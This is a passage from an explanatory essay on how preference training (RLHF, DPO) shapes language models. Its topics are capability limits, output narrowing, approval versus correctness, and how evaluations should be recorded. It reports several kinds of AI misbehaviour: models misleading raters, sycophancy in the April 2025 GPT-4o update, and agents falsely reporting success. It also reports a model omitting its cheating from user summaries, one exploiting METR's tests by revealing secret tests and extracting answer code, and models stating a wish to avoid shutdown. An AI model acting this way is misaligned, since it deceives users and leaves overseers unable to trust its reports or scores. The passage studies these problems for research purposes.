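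Zhai and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, but the gain comes from five questions won and one lost. If wins and losses were equally likely, a result at least that good would happen about 11% of the time. The gain was also exactly the same on questions where the two searches were independent, so it doesn't seem specific to dependent steps. The contrast with SFT is more convincing, because nine questions favoured reinforcement learning and only one favoured SFT. Oh and colleagues found the opposite on Sokoban, where PPO reduced the range of puzzles the model could solve, so the question is still open for agents.

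### How far this applies to preferences

Hardly anyone has run these tests on preference training. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measured success over many attempts after DPO, comparing the standard method with a variant that controls how concentrated the model's answers become. The variant did better on school maths and about equally well on programming when the number of attempts was large. This suggests that the details of preference training can affect which problems a model can solve given many attempts, but comparing two kinds of DPO doesn't show whether either one lets the model solve more than it could before.

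The limits found for RLVR should apply to RLHF as well, because the reweighting formula is the same for any reward, and PPO has to sample a good answer before it can reinforce it, whether a program or a person judges the answer. The two methods differ in their rewards. A program that checks answers always scores the right one higher if the check is sound, but human raters may not. If raters had scored the right answer in the 1% example 1 point lower than the wrong ones, its probability under the formula would have fallen to about 1 in 15,000, and the chance of finding it in a hundred attempts would have dropped from 63% to under 1%.

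On problems with checkable answers, RLVR's results are therefore probably close to the best that RLHF could achieve. RLHF might still preserve more of the model's ability to solve problems given many attempts, because it is often a shorter stage with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. But the penalty doesn't always help, since when Yue and colleagues added a small one to RLVR, the model did about as well as without it when given one attempt and much worse when given 128.

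DPO may be an exception when a stronger model has written the preferred answers. Training then exposes the weaker model to solutions it might never have produced, as distillation does. Any new ability would come from those solutions rather than from the preference labels.

### Why comparisons may not reward careful reasoning

Even if preference training only brings out abilities that a model already has, it may not bring out the most useful ones. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) assume that a model learns a set of strategies in pretraining and that later training only changes when the model uses each one. Under this assumption, they show that preference comparisons can favour the wrong strategy, even with perfectly accurate raters and unlimited data.

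In their argument, problems are voters and strategies are candidates. Here is a version with invented marks out of 10. The model can't tell the three problems apart in advance, so it has to use the same strategy on all of them. Each strategy's answer to a problem is compared with the other two strategies' answers.

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total marks | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
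| Answer directly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Work carefully and check | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| Use a different shortcut | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Careful work earns the most marks in total by a wide margin, but it doesn't come first on any problem. The direct answer is slightly crisper on the first two problems and useless on the third. A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so losing by 1 mark counts the same as losing by 9. Counting wins this way is a voting rule called the Borda count, and earlier work had shown that standard RLHF is equivalent to it. Here the Borda count picks the direct answer, while a reward based on the marks would pick careful work.

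Zhao and colleagues prove that some version of this problem exists for every model of this kind and every method that learns only from comparisons. In the worst case, the best available result is better than the trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The proof establishes that bad cases exist but gives little indication of how common they are.

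Real raters are also inconsistent, which can help. If they often disagree about close calls and rarely about obvious ones, the share of votes shows how large the differences are. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, with one point of reward per mark, careful work would beat the direct answer in about 51% of comparisons. But that depends on raters' disagreements following the formula, and Zhao and colleagues show that comparisons can fail under another plausible pattern.

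They then tested whether raters would mark down careful reasoning. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one of which backtracked to reconsider an earlier step. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. It did so both with OpenAI's instructions to its InstructGPT raters and with a much shorter version.

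That preference is reasonable when both answers are right, since going back only makes the reader wait. The harm comes on other problems, where going back would have caught a mistake, and it could be considerable on multi-step tasks. A model that gets 90% of steps right and repairs four in five of its errors would finish 67% of 20-step tasks. If training made it repair only one in five, it would finish 19%. The experiment left out pairs in which the careful answer was right and the direct one wrong, and raters who noticed the difference would surely favour the careful answer there. It also used a model as the rater, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how often it does.

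One way around the problem is to score only the final response, as Bhaskar and colleagues' reward model did, so that a model isn't penalised for backtracking in its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to reward backtracking, or to declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better. Their most promising suggestion is to collect some scores alongside the comparisons, because even a few would show that the careful strategy lost by 1 mark when it lost and won by 9 when it won.

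## How preference training narrows a model's output

Post-trained models clearly write more uniformly than base models, though a good deal of this narrowing happens before preference training starts. The narrowing might help with long tasks. A language model continues from whatever it has already written, so one oddly chosen token can send a long task off course, and a model that puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations should go off course less often. It is much less clear that narrowing has this effect in agents.

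### Better at predicting themselves

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this mechanism. It compares the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned as assistants, such as Llama 2 Chat. It attributes the differences to RLHF, but the tuned versions had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison measures the effect of post-training as a whole.

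The tuned models were worse at predicting other people's text. This held on nine collections, including web pages, recent news and conversations with assistants, the last of which most resemble the text used to tune them. Further training on each collection didn't close the gap.

Overconfidence alone could produce that result, since a model can rank the candidates for the next word correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. Li and colleagues therefore also counted how many guesses each model needed to reach the last word of a story passage. The ranking was also worse after tuning, with the average rising from 7.6 guesses to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

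On text they had generated themselves, the tuned models gave their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. If those figures held at every step, a tuned model would take its top choice ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and a base model less than 3% of the time. On text written by people, however, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

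### Outlines or stock phrases

Li and colleagues then sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts. They sampled the base models more narrowly so that both kinds of model produced a similar share of unique word sequences. Even so, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers on average, nearly twice the share for a base model. About a quarter of the tuned model's answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

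To see where the shared text fell, they aligned the hundred answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. They defined an anchor span as an identical string of at least 30 characters at the same place in at least a fifth of the answers. When the prompt asked about gene editing, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model's answers contained several anchor spans in the same order, with freer text in between, while the base model's answers had none.

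Li and colleagues suggest, as an explanation for these measurements, that anchor spans work as an outline. Planning is useful only if later steps go roughly as expected, and a model that might write anything in its third paragraph can't usefully prepare for it in the first. Training for long, coherent answers would then push a model towards passages after which its own text is easier to predict. They suspect that some trade-off between predicting all text and acting towards a goal is unavoidable.

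The experiments don't test this, because Li and colleagues didn't block the anchor spans to see whether the answers became incoherent, or measure whether any model finished a task. The spans could also be house style, since the overlap was strongest at the beginnings and ends of answers, where assistants put their stock introductions and sign-offs.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, give the house-style reading some support. They measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

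$$B = e^{\bar{H}}$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability. A model that always gave four tokens equal probability would have a branching factor of 4. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. But a base model's output narrowed in a similar way when it was given a short opening in an assistant's style, such as "Sure". Much of the narrowing may therefore occur because the post-trained model settles early on a kind of text that was already predictable under the base model.

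Yang and colleagues also found that unexpected text in the context raises the branching factor again. The tuned models' predictions were confident only for text the models had written themselves, and an agent's context is full of text it didn't write, such as error messages and web pages. A model may therefore be much less narrow in the middle of an agent task than when writing an essay.

### Unfamiliar inputs and repeated summaries

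Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared models after supervised fine-tuning with the same models after RLHF, which isolates the preference stage (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-4 judged each summary against a reference.

The RLHF model beat the SFT model on both familiar inputs and unfamiliar news articles, though the two models' performance dropped by about the same amount on the news articles. The RLHF model's advantage on news depends on the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference summary 24% of the time, and the SFT model's 8%. Human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

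Results on following instructions were more favourable to RLHF. When requests combined several steps and were unlike the training data, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance, the RLHF model's performance dropped much less than the SFT model's. These requests were the closest the study came to long tasks, but the model still wrote only a single reply and had no tools to use or mistakes to repair.

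To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They scored how many distinct word sequences the summaries contained, how much they differed in meaning, and how often they contradicted rather than implied each other. These are the scores for the largest model in a second set of experiments, the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
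|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction over implication | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After RLHF, the model wrote almost the same summary of a given post every time, but it still wrote different summaries of different posts. The variety of the LLaMA model's summaries of the same post dropped sharply on the first two measures and did not change meaningfully on the third. In early experiments on the instruction-following models, the researchers saw no meaningful loss of variety. They suspect that their measures don't work well on long answers, so the large drops seen in summaries may not carry over to longer text.

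Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on drift reduced variety further, although one would expect it to bring back the variety of the SFT model. As they raised the penalty from 0.01 to 1, the summaries also generally got worse.

### Why the reward narrows the output

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF can narrow a model even when raters like variety, because it exaggerates small majorities. Suppose 60% of raters prefer summary A to summary B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is 0.41 points higher than B's. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of A by about 58, so a model that wrote A and B equally often would now write A 98% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, it would write A 60% of the time, matching the raters.

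Narrowing can also happen without disagreement. If two answers earn the same reward, the average reward is the same whether a model uses both or only one, so maximising it doesn't encourage the model to keep both. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to this objective, and proposes scaling rewards by the inverse of an outcome's probability so that common answers don't displace equally good rare ones. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead conditions the model on a mode of answering during reinforcement learning. The 2025 paper's remedy, a variant of preference training called SPL, makes a model's attempts at a problem more varied.

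### How much happens before preference training

Other training stages often remove more variety than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its published stages on 15 tasks in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The table shows changes in the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's average.

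| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RLVR on the base model alone | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think version lost most of its variety by imitating about 2.3 million solutions from only two models. The Instruct version learned from more sources, kept more variety through SFT and then lost much of it during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data strongly affects when a model loses variety, and they recommend imitating more than one or two models. Their conclusion also fits text-davinci-002, whose uniform answers people wrongly blamed on RLHF.

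A model that stops making mistakes will also look less varied, so Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss of variety remained when they counted only correct answers. On HumanEval less than 10% remained, so most of the lost variety was wrong programs. The share was 57% to 64% on maths and 83% on IFEval.

### When narrowing helps a long task

Suppose an agent chooses among five actions at each step, picking the right one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the right action to 90%. The agent then completes a task that needs ten right actions in a row 35% of the time instead of 0.6%. It improves without learning any new action, because it takes the wrong ones less often.

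The same operation reduces accuracy when the most likely action is wrong. If the right action has a 30% chance and a single wrong one has 70%, squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% lowers the right action's chance to about 16%. On TruthfulQA, taking a majority vote over 16 answers made every Olmo 3 model less accurate, because the most common answer was often a popular misconception.

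Narrowing does the most harm after a failure. An agent that has a 20% chance of trying the right fix on each retry will find it within ten retries 89% of the time. If narrowing cuts that chance to 1%, the agent finds the fix 10% of the time and mostly repeats the step that just failed, much like the early GPT-4 agents that got stuck in loops. A model with fewer strategies also gains less from separate attempts. On HumanEval, Olmo 3 Think solved 87.7% of problems with one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

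So an agent does best if it varies its actions little while the work goes well and more once something fails. Post-training as a whole doesn't prevent this, since the post-trained models in Qin and colleagues' study were the ones more likely to try a new edit after a failed test.

### Lowering the temperature instead

If preference training helped only by reducing stray steps, sampling a base model at a lower temperature should give the same benefit without the training. At temperature $\tau$, the sampling program raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, as in the five-action example, and at zero the program always picks the most probable token.

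As a partial test, Li and colleagues sampled the base models more narrowly, but this didn't produce anchor spans. Even when the 70-billion-parameter base model was set to always output its most likely next token, its predictions of its own text were less certain than the tuned model's, even though they had sampled the tuned model broadly enough to make its text about as varied as the base model's normally is.

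In Karouzos and colleagues' results, Olmo 3's base model solved 56% of the school maths problems in GSM8K when the temperature was so low that it always chose the most probable token. Under the same setting, the Instruct version solved 80% and Think 93%. The base model was far behind even though it could solve at least 94% of the problems within 16 attempts. Taking the most common of its 16 answers added 24 points and brought it level with Instruct. It seems to matter a great deal whether the narrowing applies to finished answers, as in a vote, or to each token, as with low temperature.

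*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that lowering the temperature sharpens each choice without regard to what follows it. The alternative is to sharpen the probabilities of whole answers. In an example from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a model asked for 2 + 2 starts to plan 40% of the time and guesses 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.25 raises guessing to 84%. If planning always leads to one answer, while guessing leads to six equally likely ones, the planned answer has a probability of 40% and each guess 10%. Raising these whole-answer probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them raises planning to 98%.

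Sharpening whole answers is closely related to RLHF. If the reward for an answer were simply the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, the reweighting formula would become

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

A $\beta$ of one third would give the fourth power. Human preferences add information about which answers are good, beyond how likely the model is to produce them.

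Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that a base model can match the reasoning of one trained with reinforcement learning, without further training, if its answers are sampled from a sharpened distribution over whole sequences. The standard method is slow because it repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer. They speed it up by concentrating on the few points where the model is most uncertain, since sharpening changes little elsewhere. Like tree search, the method depends on being able to go back and change earlier steps, so it would suit planning better than acting. None of these comparisons shows whether a base model sampled this way would finish a long task with tools.

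### Stated wishes

Some people have cited a different finding as a sign that RLHF makes models more like agents. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, many of them a choice between two statements. In one question, they told the model that its company planned to shut it down and redesign it, and asked whether it felt fine about the plan. Models with more RLHF training stated a wish to avoid shutdown more often.

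Evan Hubinger, who worked on the paper, read the results as some of the most concrete evidence that models were becoming more agentic. Most of the tendencies he had in mind, including a willingness to give up short-term gains for long-term ones, increased with model size and with RLHF. A critic replied that the prompts labelled the two speakers as a human and an assistant, so the model was writing lines for an AI assistant character, and another prompt might produce a character without those tendencies. Hubinger answered that the trend was still worrying, because nobody had designed the training to make the assistant more agentic.

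The wording of the question also affected the answer. When another reader told text-davinci-003 that the redesign would probably make the model more useful, and asked for its advice instead of its feelings, the reply was to go ahead.

Narrowing may explain part of the shift. The base model usually leaned the same way as the RLHF model but stayed closer to an even split. If it chose the agent-like statement 60% of the time, raising both options' probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 would give 84% without adding a new tendency. Narrowing can't explain the whole shift, because the reward model often favoured the agent-like options more strongly than either language model did, so the reward was also pushing the model toward them.

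Under either reading, choosing a statement takes only one step. The model doesn't have to follow a plan, use tools that can fail or correct errors, so its choice isn't evidence of whether it would finish a long task. A model's statements about its abilities can also be wrong. In the same tests, the largest RLHF model was fairly confident that it could process images and audio, but it could do neither.

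## Higher approval without better work

If one answer is right and another merely looks right, a rater may not be able to tell them apart, and a reward model trained on such choices will score both about equally. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but some of that preference may have gone to answers that only looked finished and coherent. The same doubt applies to every gain that researchers have measured only by approval.

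Suppose a share $c$ of a model's work is correct, and raters approve a share $a$ of the correct work and a share $f$ of the wrong work. The overall approval rate is then

$$A = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

Training can raise $A$ by raising any of the three, but only a higher $c$ means better work. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented example: 100 attempts | Before training | After training |
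|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 45 |
| Approved by raters | 50 | 70 |
| Correct and approved | 36 | 40 |
| Wrong but approved | 14 | 30 |
| Share of approved attempts that are correct | 72% | 57% |

Approval rises from 50% to 70% while correctness stays at 45%. Of every twenty extra approvals, four go to correct work that raters used to reject, perhaps because the model now explains it better. That is a real benefit, but the other sixteen go to wrong work, so someone who relied on the raters' approval would be worse off than before.

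### An experiment with paid raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in two small models with 7 billion parameters each. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The researchers compared each model after SFT with the same model after further training with PPO, which isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

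For the passages, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

The passage model trained with either a task-specific reward model or a general one. The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about passages. The general one learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers.

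| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong work approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward, a difference too small to distinguish from no change with 250 questions. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

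The raters made an effort, using the full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

Those arguments had become more coherent. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, the model argued consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test.

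Wen and colleagues also trained versions directly on correctness. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passage questions, the model had learned to pick the right option without learning to argue for it, and many raters said they were unsure. Approval can therefore understate a real improvement, as well as suggest one that didn't happen.

### Problems in the training code

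Later work casts serious doubt on the passage results. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that the training code cut the passages to 482 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. The model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward could hardly favour correct answers, so the model could learn little except to write persuasively.

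When Fluri and colleagues reran the original setup with the general reward, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both the model and the reward model enough of the passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

A further run used the newer model and the reasoning but again cut the model's passages short and showed the reward model no passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original decline also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

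This is good evidence that the original experiment exaggerated the problem, and that training against a reward model built on ordinary preferences can make a model more accurate. It doesn't show whether the new model would mislead raters, because Fluri and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. The model still got 28% of answers wrong, and raters might find those answers more or less convincing than before.

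The programming result has less serious faults. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. The reward was also a program, which gave credit for passing the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose it because their raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, and its results agreed with a rater's judgments nearly as well as another rater's did. It approximates a hurried human judge, but this part of the study didn't train on human preferences.

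### Length and agreement

Raters tend to like long answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how two Tülu 3 models answered when asked what RLHF is. The SFT model's answer is about 290 words long. The DPO model's answer contains much the same information but is about 550 words long, with numbered lists and headings, even though that version of DPO included a control on length. One pair of answers proves little, but the pattern is common enough that the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and WildBench now correct for length.

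Some of the extra length is useful. According to the textbook, Starling Beta, a 2024 model trained with PPO, gave longer answers that helped people, and it rose ten places on Chatbot Arena. DPO improved people's ratings of Alibaba's Qwen models but lowered the models' benchmark scores.

A preference for agreement is more dangerous, because the user may be wrong. Researchers call siding with a mistaken user sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative suggestion of the wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers endorsing the mistake had a higher average score than those correcting it.

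Corrections scored higher than sycophantic answers on most questions. Choosing the best-scoring of many answers made a model less sycophantic on those questions and more sycophantic on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version over the full set.

A small difference in reward can make a model much more sycophantic. Suppose endorsing a mistake earns 0.2 points more than correcting it, and $\beta$, the weight of the penalty on drift in the RLHF objective, is 0.1. The reweighting formula multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that used to endorse the mistake 20% of the time would now do so 65% of the time. A model that strongly favored the correct answer to begin with would change much less, going from 1% to 7%.

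The bias towards agreement begins with the raters. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. But a slight preference among raters needn't produce a reward that favours agreement. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over a correction 55% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, and only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each of the nine pairings favours agreement by 0.2 points and the tenth favours correction by 2.9, so the correction scores about 0.1 points higher on average. A few errors that raters reliably catch can therefore outweigh a general preference for agreement, but if raters can't see those errors, the reward favours agreement.

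### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful", according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

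According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed on their own.

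OpenAI reported that its standard evaluations looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April it had seen that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users' ratings look good.

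Thumbs ratings, unlike the judgements of hired raters, come from the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, since someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to reward an answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested the idea, but it fits the GPT-4o case well.

### When the rater sees only the report

The reward models in the passage experiment scored arguments without seeing the passage. Wen's team defended this as realistic because people often judge work without checking everything behind it. The setup was an odd way to train a model to answer questions about a passage, but it resembles how people normally use agents. An agent may take 40 rounds of tool use to finish an office task, and the user reads only a half-page report at the end.

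If one of the 40 steps contains a mistake and a rater has time to inspect five chosen at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 12.5%. With two bad steps, the chance of finding at least one is still only 24%. A single reply is far easier to check because the rater can see all of it.

Honest reporting can even lower the agent's reward. The agent that skipped one table while moving a shop's records could have admitted this instead of reporting success. If raters approve the false report whenever they don't notice the missing table, they approve it 87.5% of the time. If they approve the honest report 30% of the time, training favours the false one, although the shop is missing the same table either way. Giving raters a count of the tables before and after the move would remove most of the false report's advantage.

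More recent models have produced similar reports. According to Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, describes a case where the model edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't. Forkast also reports that the model often left cheating out of its summaries for users, while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. OpenAI also found the GPT-5.6 models more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

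These are failures of both obedience and honest reporting in a far more capable model than the ones Wen and colleagues trained. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to reason, so GPT-5.6 Sol is not the product of RLHF alone, and no published comparison shows which training stage produced the false reports.

### Results that a program checks

Many of the gains never depended on a rater's opinion. A confident summary doesn't change whether a program passes its tests or an agent buys the right item. Agents trained on pairs ranked by success improved on scores computed by the task environment, and LN-Super did better after RLHF on mathematics problems with known answers. Persuasive writing can't explain those results, but it could explain part of the gains measured by human raters or a language model judge, including the restaurant bookings that GPT-4V checked.

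When a program checks the work, a model can still pass the check without doing the task. In Wen's programming experiment, a reward based on two easy tests did not improve correctness, but a reward based on all the tests did. A stronger checker helps, but a capable model may attack the checker itself.

METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated.

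| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

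METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its best competitors on software and research tasks. It also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. A person reading the code might well have caught an exploit that the scoring program accepted, so automatic checks and human review can each catch failures that the other misses.

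### What an evaluation has to record

To tell whether a model's work is correct or only looks correct, an evaluation has to score correctness and rater approval separately on the same attempts. The correctness score should come from a check the model never trained against, such as hidden tests or an expert with plenty of time. Along with the approval rate, researchers should report what the raters saw, how long they had, how long the answers were, and what share of the incorrect work they approved. That share is best compared on tasks the model failed both before and after RLHF, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

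An evaluation of agents also needs to record whether the model claims to have finished each task. If an agent completes 30 tasks out of 100 and claims to have completed those and 50 others, its success rate is 30%, and it made a false claim on 71% of its failures. If preference training raised the success rate and lowered the rate of false claims, the improvement would be hard to explain as merely better presentation.

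Researchers should keep the whole trajectory, meaning every thought, action and result, along with the final state of the files or accounts that the agent worked on. Without these records, nobody can check later whether the agent broke a rule or passed a test by exploiting it. Where cheating occurs, researchers should report the score under each way of counting the affected runs, and how many there were. They have to record all of this just before and just after the preference stage.

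Passing every check is limited evidence of reliability if the model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks how often the model reasons about how it will be graded, and warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Some of the checked attempts should therefore come from ordinary use, where there is no obvious grader to satisfy.
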